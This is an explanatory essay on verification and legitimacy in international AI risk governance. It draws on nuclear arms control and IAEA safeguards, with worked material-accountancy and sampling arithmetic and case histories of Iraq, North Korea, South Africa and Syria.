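# Verification and legitimacy in international AI risk governance: lessons from nuclear arms control

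## Two requirements for governing AI risk between states

International AI risk governance covers the treaties, institutions and looser understandings through which states try to limit dangers from artificial intelligence that cross borders. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the dangers. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such models, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake. Limits could apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer or a government deploys it, or when somebody uses it to do harm. Training takes enormous amounts of compute (the processing work that chips perform, usually counted in arithmetic operations). An agreement might oblige states to announce very large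 training runs in advance, to hold a model back until outsiders have tested it, or to keep their own agencies from using it to attack others.

A state that accepts such limits alone gives up speed in a technology that its rivals want for trade and war. It also gains too little safety in return, because a model that escapes control in one country, or helps someone there make a pathogen, endangers people elsewhere. Restraint therefore looks sensible to each government mainly if the others do the same, and each has to judge whether they do. Amodei wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His plan includes coordinating with such governments as far as possible, and he identifies verifying their compliance as the difficulty. In July 2026,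 according to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

Any agreement between states on AI risk faces two requirements that nuclear diplomats encountered decades earlier. One is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. The other is legitimacy, which means either that an institution has the right to make rules or that those it addresses believe it does. Much of the dispute over legitimacy is about who had a say in writing the rules.

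### The nuclear institutions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of its civilian nuclear work, in exchange for help with peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Some 190 states belong. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. When diplomats were negotiating the treaty, forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years; today there are nine. It is hard to say how much of the difference the treaty explains, since American promises to defend allies also weakened the motive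 to build a bomb. The parties' 2026 review conference ended without consensus on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

The NPT has no inspectors of its own and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States founded the agency in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed an international body to promote and regulate atomic power. The agency, based in Vienna, still helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects how they use it. Each NPT party without nuclear weapons must negotiate an agreement with the IAEA on safeguards, the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which the agency tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The agency's 182 member states elect 22 of the 35 members of its Board of Governors, which makes most of its policy.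 The agency reports to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Bilateral arms control dealt with the weapons themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, and the later START treaties capped the two countries' long-range arsenals. Under these treaties, the two rivals inspected each other. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the corresponding job in Utah. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

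### Checking inside states and checking between them

People who apply this history to AI often conflate two kinds of verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which Panda wrote with James McKeon, who also comes from nuclear policy, separates them. On their account, the IAEA does *intra*-state verification. It checks inside a country that a civilian programme is civilian, and aims to give timely warning if anyone diverts enough material to matter for a bomb. A government breaks its obligations if it cheats on safeguards or refuses to submit to them. Arms control calls for *inter*-state verification, in which the parties to an agreement judge whether each other's observed behaviour fits its limits. This kind has no standard form. Inspection under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, whereas the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from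 a distance.

Attitudes toward trust also differ. The Stimson Center contrasts "trust but verify", the motto of US-Soviet arms control, with the international inspectors' "never trust, just verify".

Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, for example, blurs two kinds of verification when it explains the success of non-proliferation. It says that adversaries needed to verify the number of warheads, and to know whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. Two armed rivals count each other's warheads under a treaty between them. The IAEA checks whether a nuclear programme is for weapons or power, mostly in countries without warheads. The two tasks required different inspectors with different rights of entry, and they rested on different bargains. Under the NPT most states accept inspection while five keep their arsenals, whereas under START each side accepted inspection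 because the other did.

AI partly fits both patterns. The states with the most to restrain are two rival great powers, which suggests arms control, but much of the activity to be checked takes place in commercial data centres, which suggests safeguards. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement with features of both. The United States and China would ban any training run above a set quantity of computation unless the developer declared it in advance and let monitors follow it. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would compare those records with inventories of chips, and could ask for access under agreed limits when something looked wrong. The agreement is bilateral and reciprocal, as in START, but it uses a standing body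 to inspect private industry, which is closer to the IAEA. Anyone designing such a scheme has to decide which precedent applies to each feature.

### The argument in four premises

Parts of the argument linking verification to legitimacy appear across much of the debate. The version below is a reconstruction, and its wording is not taken from any single author.

1. States restrain themselves only if they can tell whether others do.
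2. Telling this takes evidence from the places where the risk arises.
3. The parties to be checked control those places.
4. Those parties grant access, and keep granting it, more readily when they helped to make the rules.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, restraint depends on the consent of the parties under suspicion. Premise 4 then gives a reason to give those parties a say in the rules. Verification is the stronger requirement because it is stated as a necessary condition ("only if"), while a say in the rules only makes consent more likely, and threats or payments might also secure it. All four premises are empirical and could turn out false, though premise 3 is close to a plain description of who owns what.

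Premise 1 has the widest support among people who write about AI treaties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned early that states might agree on the rules and still find an agreement infeasible because nobody could verify compliance. A state that gave up something dangerous and useful without being able to see what its rivals were doing would refute the premise. Some treaties with weak verification are possible counterexamples. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for satellites and other remote monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. START I scored highest,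 at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, the Antarctic Treaty 17.35 and the Seabed Treaty 13.82.

The decimals suggest more precision than a two-day research sprint, with weights chosen by the team, can support. But whatever the weights, states banned biological weapons without negotiating a protocol to verify the ban, so premise 1 is false as a claim about what governments will sign. The narrower claim that states want to be able to check compliance when restraint requires a major sacrifice and a cheating rival could exploit it still holds. The treaties at the top of the list limited weapons that Washington and Moscow relied on for their security. Signing a treaty also doesn't guarantee compliance, and without inspections there is little evidence of whether the parties comply. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence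 Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that the AI dialogue the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 restrains neither side, so it doesn't count against the premise either.

Even in the narrow version, the ability to verify does not guarantee restraint. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". His hypothetical agreement assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that did expect this would lose by giving its rival warning, so it would not join however good the verification instruments were.

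The negotiations for a nuclear test ban are a good case for checking premise 2. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some evidence had to be collected on site, but the Soviet side saw each visit as an opportunity for espionage. The negotiators did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks. This supports the premise, but the test-ban monitoring that Panda and McKeon describe is now wholly remote, so how much on-site evidence a monitor needs depends on how good the instruments are. Premise 2 would be false for AI if outside observation alone could reliably detect a forbidden training run. Outside observers can see data centres and their power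 supplies, which are large, but not what the chips are computing. To check that, Daley's scheme relies on logs and on hardware that can attest to its own use, both of which need the operator's cooperation.

As for premise 3, inspectors enter a reactor or a missile plant because a government has agreed to let them in. Control over AI is more scattered. Private companies own much of the equipment and run the training, and Daley adds that a working regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services or part of a distributed training run. Anthropic decided without any treaty to give outside evaluators something like an employee's access, as Amodei announced in September 2026, and it could equally have declined. The premise would fail wherever a party could be checked at a place it does not control. For example, if a country trained its models in data centres on a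 rival's soil, the rival could inspect them without asking permission.

Premise 4 is the least secure. One could test it by comparing how readily states open their facilities under rules they helped write and under rules they had to accept from others. The premise would be false if there were no difference, or if pressure and self-interest explained all of it. The scores from Wan and colleagues provide mixed evidence. The US-Soviet treaties, which the two sides wrote together, had the deepest verification. However, Wan and colleagues attribute this to each side having the same incentive and capability to demand rigorous checks from the other. The bilateral treaties cannot separate the effect of this leverage from that of authorship, because the superpowers had both. Multilateral treaties, which many more states helped write, produced weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.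 States can also use their say in the rules to exclude inspections.

Some proposals nonetheless call for both verification and legitimacy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, calls for verification that can work between rivals with little trust in each other, and for a certifying body seen as legitimate beyond any single coalition. Panda and McKeon offer some indirect support for such proposals. They judge that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, both domestic and international, more than technical.

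### How common the nuclear comparison is

Discussions of AI governance often draw on nuclear precedents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), and the heads of leading AI companies have also invoked the agency. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched English-language journals, preprints and policy reports and found 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on institutions and agreements frequently use the IAEA as a model, and verification is a dominant theme in that group.

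The same literature contains many objections to the nuclear comparison. Software spreads and changes in ways that uranium does not, and AI moves faster than institutions respond. Private firms lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. There is no shared view of AI's danger like the one Hiroshima produced for nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Hatz responds that most of the comparisons do not require the two technologies to be alike. They provide a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, make it acceptable to discuss drastic proposals, and offer warnings. One warning bears directly on premise 4. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement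 American dominance.

Hatz reviewed only works that both engage a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so the review shows how people who use the nuclear analogy apply it, and it was always likely to favour the analogy. Critics outside that sample are harsher. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed for a general-purpose technology, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. Daley uses nuclear history throughout but limits the analogy to method. He thinks arms control scholarship helps with questions such as what a monitor can observe and what secrets an inspection exposes. He finds it less helpful on why states would agree to limits, because some of the major nuclear treaties rested on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's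 weapons, and an AI race that one side might win permanently may offer no comparable basis for agreement.

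## What verification means and how nuclear inspectors measure it

Verification needs an agreed rule that is precise enough for a breach to be identified. Inspectors can check a promise to keep all plutonium out of weapons because they can count plutonium, but they cannot check a promise to use nuclear energy responsibly. Verification also needs someone with the standing to judge the evidence, who may conclude that the party complied, that it did not, or that the evidence does not settle the matter. In June 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency's Board of Governors found that Iran had failed to meet many of its obligations. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, but it did not find that any had been.

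Trust is the expectation that a party will comply whether or not anyone checks. Rivals need little of it: *If you can't trust, then verify* credits the inspections at the missile factories with sustaining a treaty between governments that did not trust each other. Transparency is openness, whether or not a rule requires it. Since the late 1990s, a group of countries with civilian plutonium has agreed to publish yearly figures on its stocks. The figures are informative, but the arrangement gives nobody a right to check them, and a country that stops publishing breaks no treaty. Verification can also produce transparency, which Panda and McKeon list among its aims in arms control.

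Intelligence gathering requires neither a rule nor the target's consent. It overlaps with verification, since a satellite photograph can serve either purpose. Under some US-Soviet treaties, Baker recounts, each side tracked the other's weapons with only satellites (and presumably spies), and national intelligence agencies voluntarily give tips to IAEA inspectors looking for secret facilities. But a government may be unable to show others a spy's report without exposing the spy, whereas an inspector who follows agreed procedures can show the measurements to the governments on the IAEA's Board. Enforcement comes after verification and covers what other states do about a breach. The inspectors who establish the facts have no power to impose sanctions.

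### What a state declares

Safeguards start with what the state itself reports. Under Article III of the NPT, as summarised in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all relevant nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its own territory or anywhere under its control. Baker gives two reasons why the system follows material rather than bombs. Getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and both elements are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

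The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each facility. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. Inspectors walk through the buildings and compare them with the drawings, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry material around the points where the operator measures it. They want the drawings early. The original rule normally required a state to send them at least 180 days before a new facility received nuclear material, while the current rule requires the first design information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021, and the IAEA reported that, as a result, it had received no early design information on the new reactors Iran has announced.

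An unchecked declaration is worth little. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, so the visit never took place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

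### The material balance

Inside a declared plant, material accountancy works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures whatever enters or leaves each one, and periodically (usually once a year) counts what is there. The operator and the inspectors can then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

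Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and finishes with 89 kg. According to the records, it should have 90 kg left, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck inside pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Even when nothing has been taken, the balance is almost never exactly zero, and sometimes the count finds more material than the records show, which theft can't explain. Inspectors therefore have to decide whether the discrepancy is larger than ordinary error would explain, and whether it is large enough to matter for a bomb.

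For the second judgement, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of the isotope if it is less enriched. These planning thresholds allow for material lost in making a bomb. Some critics think they are too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

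Iran's stockpile shows how the unit works. The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. Shafaq News, citing Reuters' account of a confidential IAEA report, also says the stockpile would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

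Detecting a diversion is less useful if it happens too late. A *timeliness goal* is the IAEA's target for how soon it should be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity, and it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The usual goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. Inspectors use these goals to decide how often to visit and how much to check. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal and told it that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. In November 2026, according to Reuters, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities.

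### Why accounting alone is too coarse

The arithmetic becomes awkward at a large plant. Take a stylised factory that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the quantity that engineers designed Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate from spent fuel. Suppose the measurements behind its annual balance have a combined uncertainty of 1% of that throughput. The standard error of the MUF, meaning the typical size of the discrepancy at a plant where nobody has taken anything, is then

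0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

which is ten significant quantities.

Inspectors in this position have to choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they should react only when the MUF exceeds about 132 kg (1.645 standard errors). If somebody then removes 8 kg, enough for a bomb, the chance that the MUF exceeds this threshold rises from 5% to about 6%, so the accounts give practically no warning. The loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of raising the alarm. They could lower the threshold, but they would then accuse honest operators more often.

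More frequent stocktaking helps detect a sudden theft. If the plant took stock every month, about 667 kg would pass through between counts, and a 1% error would be under 7 kg (ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself). A thief who took a little each month would be harder to catch. If each month's errors were independent, they would partly cancel over the year and leave a standard error of about 23 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument was off in the same direction every month, the errors would again add up to 80 kg. Better instruments would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the significant quantity stays at 8 kg however large the plant grows.

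Inspectors therefore combine the accounts with evidence that does not depend on weighing plutonium precisely. They put seals on containers and install cameras in storage halls and along the routes by which material could leave. A seal is hard to open and close again without leaving a trace, though it does not stop anyone from opening the container. A camera can record a cask leaving through the wrong door whether it holds 8 kg of plutonium or 80 kg. Seals and cameras also save work, because inspectors who have measured and sealed a container can accept the old measurement at the next visit if the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*.

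Continuity of knowledge is easier to lose than to restore. By November 2025 the IAEA had lost it over the material at the bombed Iranian sites. Its inspectors had previously verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, but that baseline cannot show where the material went afterwards. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that the first aim of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If the seals are gone, inspectors will have to find the material and measure all of it again.

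### How many items to check

During an inspection there is rarely time to measure every item, so inspectors pick some at random. They can work out how many they need. Let a store contain N items, of which somebody has falsified d, for example by emptying a container and filling it with something else of the same weight. If inspectors check n items, each falsified one escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what chance of missing them all they can accept, written β, and solve for n:

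n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants a significant quantity has to empty ten of them, so N = 200 and d = 10. If the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing all ten, then β = 0.05, and the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.741), or about 52 containers. This slightly overestimates the number needed, since the exact chance of missing all ten with 52 checks is about 4.5%. Inspectors can leave almost three quarters of the store unopened because finding one falsified container is enough to expose the scheme.

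The number of items inspectors must check depends heavily on how much material each one holds. If each container held 8 kg, a cheat would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200. A cheat could also get 8 kg by taking 5% from each of the 200 smaller containers, which hold 0.80 kg each. Under the formula, inspectors would then need to check only three, but their instrument would have to distinguish 0.76 kg from 0.80 kg, which a quick radiation reading may not do. Inspectors therefore run fast, crude tests on many items and slow, precise ones on a few.

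All of this assumes that inspectors choose containers at random, that they recognise a falsified item when they measure it, and that the list of 200 containers is complete. Sampling from that list cannot reveal a store that the state never declared.

### The annual conclusion and the workload behind it

Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state. The basic finding is that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For some states the agency draws the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which means inspectors also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the IAEA's report on 2025, notes that 75 states received the broader conclusion, while the agency was still evaluating 63 others that had the necessary agreements in force.

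The agency may withhold a conclusion for reasons other than suspicion. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside the country's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although the agency found nothing there to suggest proliferation. The agency also draws no conclusion for states that keep an outdated version of the *small quantities protocol*, an arrangement that exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most of the usual procedures. The agency also could not draw a conclusion about the declared material at several Iranian facilities, and in that case the European Union blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

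The IAEA's figures for 2025, as given in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), convey the size of the operation:

| Activity in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| In-field verifications | nearly 3,000, in 191 states |
| Samples collected | nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | more than 2,800 |
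| Seals verified | more than 24,000 |

Earlier years looked similar. The IAEA reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024, or two to three per site on average. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most sites hold material with a deadline longer than one month, so inspectors can concentrate on the sensitive sites, where two or three visits a year would fall far short of a one-month goal. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. These figures measure effort and do not establish how likely the agency would be to catch a determined cheat.

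Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, describes its working environment as more complex, technologically demanding and financially strained than ever (quoted in Madden 2026, *Viewpoint*). Madden, who evaluates safeguards for the agency, recommends that companies plan for inspection when they design a plant, because retrofitting is expensive and a suitable layout reduces the burden on both operator and inspector.

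### How much verification is enough

Inspectors must check far more items to be certain of catching every violation than to be very likely to, yet some people would accept a treaty only with that certainty. In the store of 200 containers, ten of which are falsified, checking 52 gives roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified container, and checking 74 gives about 99%. Certainty requires checking 191, and even then it applies to only one storeroom and assumes that the instruments never fail.

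American governments have usually asked for a less demanding standard, called *effective verification*. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave its best-known definition when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty in 1988. The United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under this standard, it is acceptable that smaller violations might go undetected. When both superpowers had thousands of warheads, a handful of hidden missiles would have made little difference to what either could do in a war.

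The IAEA's goals have the same structure, with one significant quantity corresponding to the militarily significant breach and the timeliness goal to the warning time. The numbers are much tighter because a first bomb transforms a state's position. At the stylised plutonium plant, the smallest theft that accounting alone would reliably detect is 33 times one significant quantity, so seals, cameras and inspections have to close the gap. If an AI treaty counted compute, its negotiators would have to decide how much hidden computation matters and how quickly others could react.

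One objection to effective verification is that "significant" and "in time" are political judgements. Two senators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable, because one thinks fifty hidden missiles would matter and the other does not. A rival could also test the limits with breaches that are individually trivial. The first Bush administration tried to address this in 1992 by telling the Senate that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations. The objection is fair, but demanding certainty also involves a political judgement, because it treats every breach as intolerable, and in practice it rules out nearly any agreement.

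Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case. They accept that governments cannot ignore the worst outcomes, especially when misuse of a technology would be grave. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and the corresponding fears about AI are that a superintelligence escapes control or an adversary crosses a key threshold first. But uncertainty about what an adversary can do is itself harmful, and good verification reduces that uncertainty. By this reasoning, an imperfect verification system can be worth having if it removes enough uncertainty for governments to stop preparing for the worst.

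Their warning is persuasive if there would be time to recover from a single breach. It is less persuasive to anyone who thinks one secret training run could give a rival a permanent advantage. On that view, even a small breach is significant and detection would never come early enough, so effective verification would be almost as demanding a standard as certainty. The dispute is then about how decisive a lead in AI would be, which better inspection cannot settle.

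Baker argues that weak verification is less likely to deter or stop cheating, and that it tempts honest parties to cheat first because they expect others to do so. He weighs these dangers against the limits on what states will accept, which exist partly because inspections are costly and expose secrets. In Baker's 2023 review, the strongest widely used systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. An undetected violation would be missing from that record, so the systems may look somewhat more effective than they were. None of them offered certainty, but states relied on them for decades.

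## Why inspecting declared sites was not enough

Accounting and sampling start from the state's own list, so inspectors check a declaration for both *correctness* (whether what the state declared is true) and *completeness* (whether the state declared everything it had to). They can test correctness by going to the declared places and measuring what is there. Testing completeness requires *visibility*, a monitor's ability to observe the places and activities from which a risk arises. Visibility is hard to get because a government that builds a secret plant will put it where it expects no monitor to look.

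Since the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT parties has covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not. On routine visits, though, inspectors could enter only agreed points inside declared facilities. They could request a *special inspection* elsewhere, but had never carried one out at an undeclared site before 1991.

### Iraq before 1991

Most of the important nuclear material Iraq declared was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large complex near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and correctly concluded that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings at Tuwaitha were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and Iraq was building a full-scale enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq relied mainly on a 1940s method that uses huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes.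 Other countries had abandoned it as inefficient, so few people outside Iraq were looking for it.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go wherever they wanted, which no safeguards agreement had ever allowed. A defector told Western governments about the magnets. In June, inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment away and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In September, they seized documents on weapon design.

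After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors counted the fuel again in November 1990, and it was still there. Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

### North Korea in 1992

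In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single batch in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The IAEA tested this claim with chemistry. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel also removes the americium, so the decay works like a clock that starts at separation. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms left, the age in years is

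t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A/P) ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + A/P)

A ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 0.10 means two years and 0.16 means three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every speck of it in the plant should have been about the same age, but swabs from the equipment pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Americium left behind by incomplete separation can make plutonium look older than it is, but the isotopes in the plant's waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium.

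The analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The undeclared plutonium could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb. The answer probably lay in two suspected waste stores, which North Korea had disguised and American satellites had photographed. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and soon announced it was leaving the NPT.

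### South Africa after 1991

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before joining the NPT in July 1991. Its declaration covered the leftover nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. Inspectors had to find out whether the country had declared all the uranium it had secretly enriched since the 1970s. The government offered access to any place the agency reasonably asked to see and handed over years of operating records from its pilot enrichment plant. Inspectors used the records to calculate a material balance for the plant's whole history, comparing the uranium-235 that went in with what came out as product and waste, to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made.

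In March 1993, about eighteen months into this work, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team. The team compared the dismantling records with the recovered uranium, interviewed staff, and watched South Africa make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. That year the agency reported finding no sign of missing material or of a surviving weapons programme.

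South Africa had destroyed many of its design documents before inspectors could see them, so the inspectors had to rely on consistency among the remaining records, the physical evidence and the staff's accounts. That consistency was convincing largely because the government wanted to be believed and kept answering questions. A state with something left to hide could have done only the minimum its agreement required, as North Korea did.

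### Syria from 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern Syrian province of Deir al-Zor. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the rubble and built a new one on the site. The United States briefed the IAEA seven months after the strike and released photographs from inside the original building. Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008, and their swabs picked up particles of processed uranium. The government blamed Israeli missiles for the particles and refused further visits. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions.

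The investigation advanced again in 2024, the year rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Shetty (2025) reports that samples taken that year at one of three suspect locations contained processed natural uranium particles. The new government promised unrestricted access, and on 17 July 2026 it told the agency about a store that Assad had never declared. Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the contents. They found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, according to Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so the metal contained roughly 520 kg of that isotope, or about seven significant quantities of 75 kg each. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared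 Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) adds that inspectors saw large stocks of graphite, which slows neutrons in some reactors that run on natural uranium.

Excavation at the bombed site uncovered the kind of cooling equipment a reactor needs. Grossi said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The IAEA concluded that Assad's government should have declared the reactor, a fuel plant and the store. Finding the uranium took nineteen years and a revolution. Syria's new government has since supplied the missing reports, and the agency has put cameras in the store. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the Board agreed by consensus on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach.

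### New instruments and wider rights

After Iraq, the IAEA began using methods that do not depend on a state's own list, including *environmental sampling*. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed particles of uranium or plutonium, which workers carry around on their shoes and clothes. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for these particles and measures the isotopes in each one. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains some ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure. The laboratory measures particles individually because a single highly enriched grain mixed with ordinary uranium dust would not show up in an average.

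A uranium particle shows that material was present, but not necessarily that anyone handled it there. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said it had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the agency later found this broadly consistent with its evidence. Syria said the particles found in Syria came from missiles, but they did not match what one would expect from munitions. Inspectors also need access to a site before they can take swipe samples.

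Taking satellite images requires no such permission. The images show new buildings, roads, trenches and security fences, and comparing them over time can reveal work in progress. In the North Korean case the agency depended on images from the United States, but since about 2000 it has been able to buy sharp images commercially. It can use them to check a state's description of a site or to choose where to send inspectors. However, they don't show what is under a roof. According to the American briefing in 2008, Syria disguised its reactor as an ordinary building and ran the cooling water through buried pipes to avoid building a cooling tower that could reveal the reactor.

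The agency could take swabs at declared sites and buy images under its existing agreements. It needed new consent from states for anything more, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a separate agreement that each state may accept or decline.

| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and ten-year plans |
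| Where inspectors may go | On routine visits, agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and places the agency names for taking environmental samples |
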